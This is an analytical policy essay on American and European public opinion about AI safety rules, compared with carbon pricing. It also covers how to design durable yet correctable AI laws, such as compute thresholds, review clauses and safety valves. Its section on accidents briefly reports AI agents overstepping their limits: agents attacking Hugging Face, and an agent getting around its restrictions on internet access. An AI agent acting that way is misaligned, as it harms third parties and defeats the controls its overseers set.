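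Job losses are a weaker argument against AI rules than they were against carbon pricing. Opponents of carbon prices could warn that factories and mines would close. But *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reports that seven in ten Americans thought in March 2026 that AI would cut jobs. Many of them may think a rule that slows AI down would protect their jobs.

None of these questions mentioned a sum of money, a delayed product or a refused request. A researcher could describe the same testing law to everyone but randomly vary its stated drawback. Some people would read that it had no drawbacks for them, and others that it added $2 a month to a subscription, delayed new models by three months or made AI models refuse one health question in twenty. Comparing the groups would show how much each drawback reduced support.

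### What happened to support in Washington State?

Even surveys that tell people what the rules would cost might overstate support, because respondents haven't been exposed to months of hostile advertising. In November 2016, 59% of voters in Washington State rejected a carbon tax that would have returned most of the money through a lower sales tax. The economists Soren Anderson and Ioana Marinescu and the political scientist Boris Shor estimated that the campaigns over this proposal and a second one in 2018 reduced support by about 20 percentage points.

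After a fall of that size, only some AI rules would keep majority support. Quinnipiac's 86% for independent safety standards would become 66%. The AI Policy Institute's 65% for required reviews would become 45%, and its 59% for national security testing would become 39%. Whether an enacted law would keep a majority therefore depends largely on which poll question it most resembles.

Support may fall by less than twenty points for a rule that only developers pay for. Opponents of a testing law would have to persuade voters that it affected them at all, whereas opponents of Washington's carbon tax could point to the price of petrol. Support may fall by more than twenty points for a law that makes chatbots refuse requests, because users would notice the refusals without any advertising.

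### Do the data centre votes show that AI is different?

Unlike drivers, AI companies are unpopular, and voters may not mind rules that burden them. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the companies' leaders, and 53% thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. People who expect AI products to do harm lose little when those products are delayed.

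Voters acted on some of these doubts on 3 November 2026. CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures to restrict data centres in ten states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Trapnell (2026) reported in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* that all but one of the votes went against the data centres. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Four communities there banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and five others banned them outright.

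These communities gave up the jobs, investment and property tax that data centres can bring. The results fit wider opinion. In a national Quinnipiac poll, 72% said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. Trapnell cites an Ohio poll in which 71% favoured a temporary ban on building data centres. Sherrod Brown, who won the state's Senate race, had made data centres central to his campaign and called his opponent "the face of data centers".

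But the votes barely affect people's own use of AI. People in a town that bans data centres can still use chatbots that run on computers elsewhere. If enough towns did the same, computing power might become scarcer and AI more expensive, but no single town's vote would noticeably change the price. A national safety rule, by contrast, could delay or restrict the product for everyone who voted for it.

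The votes also had little to do with the safety of AI models. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) mentions electricity costs, land use and local control. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) describes anger over utility costs and pollution. Many people were therefore trying to keep their energy bills down, as were many voters who opposed carbon prices. The same voters could turn against a safety rule if it made something they used more expensive.

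An AI Policy Institute experiment connects the two issues. When likely voters had to choose between a local ban on data centres and data centres with no special rules for AI, 57% chose the ban and 21% the data centres. When the data centres came with safety requirements and other protections, support for the ban fell to 38%, and 47% chose to allow them. Some of the opposition may therefore be to an industry without rules. But the protections included retraining for workers, so something other than safety may have changed people's minds.

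### Would people who use AI support the rules?

Younger voters are less supportive of safety rules, and they are among the people most likely to notice a delay or a refusal. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 50% of those aged 18 to 34 preferred required reviews to voluntary ones, compared with 65% of all voters. In the younger group, 41% were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of people aged 65 or over. The age gap helps the rules for now, because older Americans are more likely to vote.

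Support for safety rules could fall as more people come to rely on AI. In Gallup's 2025 survey, 46% of AI users trusted AI to make fair decisions, compared with 31% of all adults. People who trusted it were also more likely to want rapid development. But AI users may be more trusting only because people who already like AI are more likely to use it.

Other evidence suggests that using AI doesn't make people oppose regulation. Quinnipiac reported in March 2026 that Americans were using AI more while their views of it were getting worse. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, people who knew more about AI were more supportive of regulating it. People who expected AI to affect them personally also preferred safety more strongly, though some of them were probably thinking about their jobs rather than about losing a chatbot they use.

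The public has briefly lost a leading model because of a government decision once, when export controls took Claude Fable 5 offline for almost three weeks from 12 June 2026. The AI Policy Institute had finished its survey the day before, so its results don't reflect any reaction to the outage. Less than three months after the model returned, 86% of Americans supported safety standards in Quinnipiac's poll, so the outage did no obvious lasting damage to public support. This is weak evidence, because people could still use other models and many respondents had probably never used Fable 5.

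### Is AI becoming a party issue?

Democrats and Republicans differ much more in how worried they are about AI than in which rules they support. In September 2026, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*. In AP-NORC's poll that month, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. But in the AI Policy Institute's survey in June, 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans chose mandatory standards over no regulation.

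The gap between liberals and conservatives in worry about AI ending humanity is new. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were worried in 2023. The share has since risen to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, at 44%.

What political leaders say may explain part of this. President Trump has opposed slowing AI development because he fears that China would gain an advantage, and this may have kept conservatives from growing more concerned. Yet over half of Republicans think AI is moving too fast, so he has not persuaded most of his own party's voters. Democrats have not won the public's trust on AI either. In AP-NORC's poll, 23% thought the Democrats would handle AI better, 21% preferred the Republicans, and 39% trusted neither party to handle it well.

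Opinions about regulation can also depend on who is in charge. By February 2026, Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans that the government could regulate AI effectively, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*. The most likely reason is that a Republican was president. Distrust of the government itself could hurt support too. In focus groups on AI messages in the summer of 2026, some people feared officials would enforce rules incompetently, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?", according to Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026).

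In other countries the party divide seems small so far. Lundgren and Tallberg found no link between left-right ideology and support for regulating AI in the seven countries they studied. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), using European survey data, finds that people's support for legal requirements depended heavily on whether they thought existing rules went far enough, and did not simply follow partisan cues.

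Carbon pricing suggests that support for AI rules could fall if a major party campaigned on their cost. In Ontario, only 32% of Conservative supporters backed carbon pricing in 2020. If Republican support for mandatory AI standards fell from 77% to that level, total support would drop by about 15 points, from 78% to 63%, because Republicans made up about a third of the AI Policy Institute's sample. A majority would still support the standards, but their survival could depend on which party won the next election.

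Neither party currently has much reason to campaign against AI safety rules. Claims Journal reports that many candidates from both parties campaigned against the expansion of AI in 2026. Defending faster AI would put a party on the less popular side, unless a rule had already deprived voters of something they wanted. Abbott and Poilievre both attacked a charge on something people already paid for and wished were cheaper.

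How a law describes its purpose could also affect whether the parties divide over it. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 65% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats supported national security testing, while 61% of Republicans and 67% of Democrats supported government-led safety standards. A law that covered both could give each party something to defend, but it would not reassure everyone about China. Some conservative men in Engagious' focus groups feared that China would not restrain itself if America did, and most of them wanted a binding international agreement.

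### Do accidents make people want rules?

The incidents of summer 2026, including the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, seem to have changed opinion less than one might expect. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* found that 63% of Americans already thought AI was advancing too quickly in February, and AP-NORC found 64% in September. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because 16% of Pew's respondents said they weren't sure.

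In Quinnipiac's two polls, the share of Americans expecting more harm than good from AI in their daily lives hardly changed between March and September. Opposition to a local data centre rose from 65% to 72%, but higher electricity prices explain the rise at least as well as rogue AI agents do.

One reason may be that most people already wanted rules. In May, before the incidents, nearly eight in ten registered voters thought it extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). In a February and March survey, 65% of respondents, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center, *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*). The incidents may have strengthened opinions people already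 held, which a simple percentage would not show.

The incidents also weren't the kind people fear most. Even in September, 52% told Quinnipiac they were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, while 33% were more concerned about AI agents acting on their own. Few Americans lost anything when the agents attacked Hugging Face. Lundgren and Tallberg compare AI with nuclear energy, where opinion has reacted strongly to major events. An AI accident that hurt ordinary people might therefore affect opinion much more than the incidents so far.

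Warnings about AI seem less likely than accidents to increase public interest in regulating it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) finds little strong evidence that prominent warnings have done so since the launch of ChatGPT, and argues that people respond badly to hearing about threats to human survival.

The 2026 polls can't show how quickly attention fades. Quinnipiac's polls were six months apart, so support could have jumped in July and partly fallen back by September without anyone measuring it. The September polls also began only four days after another OpenAI agent got around its limits on internet access, when concern may have been unusually high. Measuring the decline would require asking the same question every few weeks after an accident.

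Even a slow decline in support could matter, because laws take a long time to affect anyone. New York's RAISE Act took nine months to reach its final form and will take effect about 18 months after the legislature first passed it. Suppose an accident adds 15 points to support for a testing law, and that gain shrinks by 10% each month. About 6 points would be left after nine months, and only about 2 after 18. The accident could help pass the law, but by the time the law imposed any costs, support would be only slightly higher than before the accident.

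## How can a rule be hard to repeal and still easy to correct?

When a legislature makes an AI law hard to change, it protects the law from opponents but also makes its mistakes harder to fix. If the law names particular tests and a new kind of model makes them useless, developers may have to keep paying for them for years. A fuel tax can stay much the same for decades because burning a litre of petrol always releases the same amount of carbon, but AI models can change within months. However, if officials can rewrite the tests in a week, they can replace them with easier ones just as quickly.

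Jordan and Moore's *Durable by Design?* studied European policies on biofuels, cars and industrial emissions, and found that the most durable and effective ones made some parts hard to change and left others flexible enough to adjust as circumstances changed. The difficulty in writing an AI law this way is choosing which parts should be hard to change.

### Who has to agree to a change?

A veto point is a person or body that must consent before a rule can change. The number of veto points depends on the rule's legal form. All the examples in the table are American except the treaty.

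| Legal form | Who can undo it | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Executive order** | The president alone | The same day |
| **Agency rule** | The agency, after publishing a proposal, taking comments and giving reasons that will stand up in court | Usually a year or more |
| **Federal statute** | The House, the Senate and the president | Months, if they agree at all |
| **Voter initiative in California** | The voters, unless the initiative lets legislators amend it | Often not until the next statewide election |
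| **Treaty** | Any member can usually leave, but changing the text takes agreement among members | A year's notice to leave the Paris climate agreement |

An executive order is easy to correct but also easy to revoke, as Biden's was. An agency rule is harder to repeal because a court can require the agency to justify the repeal. In 1981 the Reagan administration cancelled a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that the road safety agency had not adequately explained the cancellation, and the agency issued a new version of the rule in 1984.

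Most American statutes have extra protection from repeal because ending debate in the Senate usually takes 60 of the 100 votes. Budget bills need only a simple majority, which is how Republicans cut the clean energy credits in 2025 without any Democratic votes. A duty to test AI models raises no money and has little to do with the budget, so its opponents would normally need 60 votes, as the banks did when Congress loosened Dodd-Frank.

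Veto points block good changes as readily as bad ones. If three bodies must agree and each accepts 60% of proposals independently of the others, about 22% get through. Some laws deal with this by making some kinds of change easier than others. Californians expanded their privacy law by ballot initiative in 2020, and legislators can amend it by a simple majority, but only in ways that further its purpose. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, a two-thirds vote can speed up cuts in a chemical the treaty already covers, and the decision binds every member. Adding a new chemical requires a formal amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

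### Price ceilings and permit reserves

A safety valve lowers the cost of a rule without a new vote. The simplest one in a permit market is a price ceiling, where the government sells as many extra permits as companies want at a set price. Nobody has to pay more than that price, but emissions have no firm limit. With a permit reserve, the government releases a fixed number of extra permits when the price passes a set level. This pushes the price down but may not keep it below that level.

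Europe's planned market for heating and road fuels will have a reserve of this kind, with the €45 trigger mentioned earlier. The reserve can release 40 million permits twice a year, according to Mondo Visione. Carbon Market Watch warned in *Changes to ETS2 take pressure off fossil fuels* (2025) that such changes would weaken the market's climate ambition. The loss is limited, though, because the reserve started with 600 million permits, and releasing 80 million a year would empty it in seven and a half years.

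Agence Europe's *ETS2 European Commission sets out its proposals for revising Market Stability Reserve* reports that 19 governments had asked for this stronger "soft price cap". The EU could provide it without reopening the directive that created the market. This mattered because five countries raised the idea of postponement when ministers discussed the proposals, and renegotiating the directive would have given them a chance to pursue it.

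### How Europe repaired its first carbon market

The EU's older market, for power stations and industry, had the opposite problem. Its price collapsed in the 2008 recession, fell below €5 in 2013 and stayed under €10 until 2018. The EU held back 900 million permits from auctions between 2014 and 2016, then created the Market Stability Reserve, which started in 2019.

This reserve follows a formula. Every May, officials publish the number of unused permits in circulation. In the reserve's first years, if the number was above 833 million, the reserve withheld permits equal to 24% of that number from auctions over the 12 months from September. With 1.5 billion unused permits, for example, it would have withheld 360 million. If the number fell below 400 million, the reserve would release 100 million.

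*Review of the EU ETS Market Stability Reserve*, written for the Commission, credits the reserve with helping to restore confidence in the market, though other reforms also pushed the price up. It also describes several faults. The reserve needed at least 20 months to complete its first response to a shock. A surplus of 830 million permits triggered no withdrawal, but a surplus of 835 million triggered a withdrawal of more than 200 million. The formula also didn't account for why companies were holding permits. If companies were saving them because they expected a tighter cap, the reserve would take permits out of a market that was already short.

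In 2023 the EU removed the sudden jump by making withdrawals grow gradually just above the trigger. The formula still adjusts withdrawals without politicians having to vote on each change. Carbon Pulse's *EU’s Market Stability Reserve to withdraw another 190.5 mln allowances from ETS* (2026) reports that the latest yearly withdrawal is 85 million permits smaller than the one before, because the surplus has shrunk.

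Politicians did vote on what happens to permits inside the reserve. Since 2023 the EU has cancelled those above a limit, 3.2 billion of them by the end of 2024, according to the European Commission's *EU reinforces the stability and predictability of its carbon market* (2026). Agence Europe reported that the permit price approached €100 early in 2026, and on 1 April the Commission proposed to stop the cancellations.

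Parliament's environment committee wanted to keep cancelling permits but raise the limit from 400 million to 650 million, according to MLex's *European Parliament environment committee backs expanded carbon market reserve* (2026). In October, Parliament and national governments agreed on 700 million, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens carbon market rules but keeps controversial invalidation tool* (2026). Parliament approved the deal on 24 November by 403 votes to 78, with 146 abstentions, according to Votemap's *A higher threshold for cancelling allowances in the ETS reserve*.

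The change took almost eight months, and because of the veto points, the result was a higher limit rather than an end to cancellation. This still dilutes the rule, since up to 300 million more permits could eventually return to the market. But the reserve may also have protected the market itself, because governments worried about prices could argue over a single number.

The parts of a law that can be adjusted tend to be adjusted repeatedly. The European Parliament's *Market stability reserve for the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS)* explains that a 2018 law introduced the cancellations and a 2023 law rewrote the limit, three years before the latest change. A company planning a steel plant can count on the carbon market existing, but not on the details of the formula staying the same.

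### The UK's Climate Change Act

Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 set a legally binding target for emissions in 2050 but left open how to meet it. Governments must set an emissions limit for each five-year period, called a carbon budget, 12 years in advance. An independent body, the Climate Change Committee, recommends the level of each budget and reports on progress every year. Carbon Brief's *Factcheck* (2025) points out that ministers have to answer the committee but don't have to follow its advice, and that the Act does not tell them which policies to use.

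The long notice gives companies time to plan. It also means that the ministers who choose a budget will rarely be in office when the country has to meet it, which probably makes ambitious budgets easier to pass. This timing weakens the pressure on ministers to plan how to meet the budgets, but courts restore some of it. In 2022 the High Court ruled that the government's plan for meeting its targets was unlawful because it lacked detail, and in 2024 it rejected the revised plan.

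According to Oxford University's Smith School, governments often changed their climate policies under the Act, which frustrated investors, but the framework stayed stable. The target was also easy to strengthen. In 2019 a Conservative government raised it from an 80% cut in emissions to net zero through an order approved by Parliament rather than a new act.

However, the Act would not be hard to repeal. A British government with a majority in the House of Commons can repeal almost any law, and the House of Lords can usually delay it by only about a year. The Act's real protection was agreement between the parties. In 2008, 131 Conservative MPs voted for the Act and five against, but that agreement has now gone.

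ECIU's *Analysis* notes that both Houses must approve each carbon budget, but the sixth, in 2021, did not get a full debate in the Commons. The seventh was far more contentious. MPs approved it in June 2026 by 329 votes to 93, with 85 Conservatives against and none in favour, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Draft Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026). A day earlier, the Lords had voted 61 to 60 to express regret about the budget, as UK Parliament's *Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026) records, though this did not block it.

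In October 2025 the Conservatives promised to repeal the UK's Climate Change Act and abolish the committee it created. The party's *Repeal the Climate Change Act* (2025) argues that the Act makes people poorer, gives an unelected body control of energy policy and lets opponents of roads and runways delay them in court. Ward, replying for the London School of Economics, cites an official estimate that reaching net zero would cost a net £116 billion between 2025 and 2050, or roughly £70 per person per year.

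The complaint about the committee is weak because the committee only gives advice, which a minister can ignore. David Cameron, as Conservative leader in 2006, had wanted an independent body with the power to adjust the targets. The complaint about the courts is stronger because a judge can order a minister to write a better plan for meeting a target that an earlier parliament chose.

On 27 November 2026 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, announced that all Conservative candidates would have to sign a commitment to repeal the Act before they could stand (Self, 2026, *Badenoch orders Tory candidates to sign ‘covenant’ on leaving ECHR*). Like Abbott and Poilievre, she has left herself little room to settle for a smaller change.

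### Adjustable parts for an AI law

A legislature could put the duty to test dangerous models in a statute and let an agency change the details, starting with the amount of computing power that brings a model under the law. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) gives the figure in Biden's executive order as 10²⁶ operations and the EU's as 10²⁵. The European Commission can change the EU's figure itself, unless Parliament or national governments object. In California, a state department will recommend changes to the law's definitions every year from 2027, but the legislature has to pass them.

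An agency that can correct a threshold can also make the law largely ineffective by raising the threshold tenfold. The statute can make this harder by stating the threshold's purpose, requiring the agency to publish its evidence and independent advice, and requiring more of both when a change would cover fewer models. But if the original threshold was too strict, that last requirement will make the mistake last longer.

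Procedures can't guarantee good faith either. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) models a government that inherits its predecessor's procedures for using AI in public administration. In the model, once those procedures deter blatant abuse, standardising them further can help a hostile successor learn what will pass review. An AI regulator could likewise collect all the required evidence and advice, then raise the threshold anyway.

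Test methods change even faster than computing power, so a law can refer to a technical standard instead of describing the tests. If the law names the 2026 edition, the tests stay frozen until somebody amends it. Naming the latest edition keeps the tests current, but it also lets the standards body change what the law requires, and many of that body's experts often come from companies. The law could keep the final decision with a public authority by requiring a regulator to approve each new edition before it takes effect.

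Review clauses and sunset dates both force a legislature to look at a rule again, but if it then does nothing, a rule with a review clause continues and a rule with a sunset date ends. The American ban on certain semi-automatic weapons, passed in 1994, expired in 2004 because Congress did not renew it, so opponents never had to win a vote to repeal it. If an AI law needed renewal every four years and had an 80% chance each time, it would have about a 51% chance of lasting beyond 12 years. Sunset dates suit emergency powers better than testing duties that a well-funded industry wants to end.

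Safety valves need more care in AI than in carbon markets. Releasing some extra carbon permits is acceptable if it keeps the market in place, because one extra tonne of carbon does very little harm, but one dangerous model could do a great deal. A sensible valve would relax the duties that matter least for safety, for instance by extending a paperwork deadline when the regulator has a backlog. It could also let a model that had passed the main tests go on sale while minor checks continued. It shouldn't let an untested model go on sale just because the queue is long.

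### How a fixed threshold goes wrong

By April 2025, developers had publicly released about two models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast 81 by the end of 2028, with a 90% range of 45 to 148. At the lower threshold of 10²⁵, the number would rise from about 30 to 165. If every model above 10²⁶ needed a test costing $5 million (an invented price), the total cost would grow from $10 million to $405 million, most of it for testing models well behind the frontier.

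A threshold that moves with the largest training run would avoid this growth. In the same forecast, the median number of models within a factor of ten of the largest run stays at 14 to 16. But a moving threshold can miss dangerous models, because developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing power.

The table uses invented figures to follow one dangerous ability over two years. It assumes that each year the largest run quadruples and the computing power needed for the ability falls by two-thirds.

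| | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| **Largest training run** | 5 × 10²⁶ | 8 × 10²⁷ |
| **Smallest run that produces the ability** | 1 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| **Fixed threshold of 10²⁶** | Covers it | Misses it |
| **Threshold at a tenth of the largest run** | 5 × 10²⁵, covers it | 8 × 10²⁶, misses it by more |

By 2028 the fixed threshold covers dozens of ordinary models but misses a small one that can do real damage. Raising the threshold would save money but miss more small models, and lowering it would do the reverse. Even an agency with the power to change the threshold couldn't find a number that excluded the ordinary models and still covered the dangerous small one.

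*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that computing power may be most useful for initially identifying models that need a closer look. Suppose the law required a $50,000 screening test for every model above 10²⁵ and a full $5 million test only for those that showed a dangerous ability. If 15 of the 165 models did, the total would be about $83 million, a fifth of the cost of fully testing every model above 10²⁶. The screening would also cover the small model that the higher threshold missed.

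The expensive duties would then depend on what a model can do, so their trigger wouldn't go out of date as training became cheaper. The screening test would go out of date, and eventually so would the 10²⁵ threshold, so an agency should be able to change both quickly.

### Should early AI rules last at all?

A serious argument against making early AI rules durable is that they may be wrong, because nobody can yet measure AI's risks well. *Data-Centric AI Governance* argues, for example, that compute thresholds encourage the belief that only very large models have frontier abilities. A durable law based on that belief could divert money and attention from smaller models for years.

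In a simple example, being able to correct a mistake more than doubles a rule's expected value. Suppose a new rule has a 60% chance of doing 10 units of good a year and a 40% chance of doing 10 units of harm a year. Over ten years, its expected value is 20 if nobody can change it. If a review after two years always removed a harmful rule and always kept a good one, the expected value would be 52.

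Real reviews also give opponents a chance to repeal good rules. If a good rule had only a 50% chance of surviving the review, the value would fall to 28, which is still better than the unchangeable rule. Below a one-in-three chance, the unchangeable rule would be better. The numbers are invented, and the example uses a review that always catches a bad rule. Judging by this example, a government should probably accept a fair amount of political risk to be able to learn.

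The other objection, a democratic one, is that today's majority has no obvious right to tie the hands of a later one that knows more about AI. Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison in 1789 that the earth belongs to the living, and proposed that every law should expire after 19 years. The Conservative complaint about court-enforced climate targets belongs to this tradition, whatever the party's motives.

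Defenders of durable rules can answer that inaction binds later majorities too. If a company publishes the weights of a dangerous model, no future parliament can recall them. That argument is sound for irreversible harm, but on its own it could justify entrenching almost any precaution. It works best for duties to test models and report incidents, because these give later majorities more information and leave them free to decide how to use it.

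A safety rule achieves little if companies expect it to disappear. Suppose a developer can spend $20 million on a permanent testing system that saves it $8 million a year compared with hiring temporary help. The system pays for itself only if the rule lasts at least two and a half years. If the developer thinks the rule has a 10% chance of repeal each year, it can expect about ten years of savings and will build the system. If it thinks the chance is above 40%, it expects the rule to last less than two and a half years, and temporary help is cheaper.

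British business groups made a similar point about the Climate Change Act. They warned that the Conservative pledge to repeal it would undermine investment, even though no one could carry out the pledge for years (Murray, *'A terrible decision for business'*).

Companies can cope with changes they can predict. The EU publishes the formula for its reserve and the size of the permit surplus, so traders can estimate how many permits the reserve will withhold and act beforehand. An AI regulator could similarly announce when it will review its thresholds and what evidence would lead it to change them. A developer could then invest in testing without knowing exactly which tests it would be running in three years.
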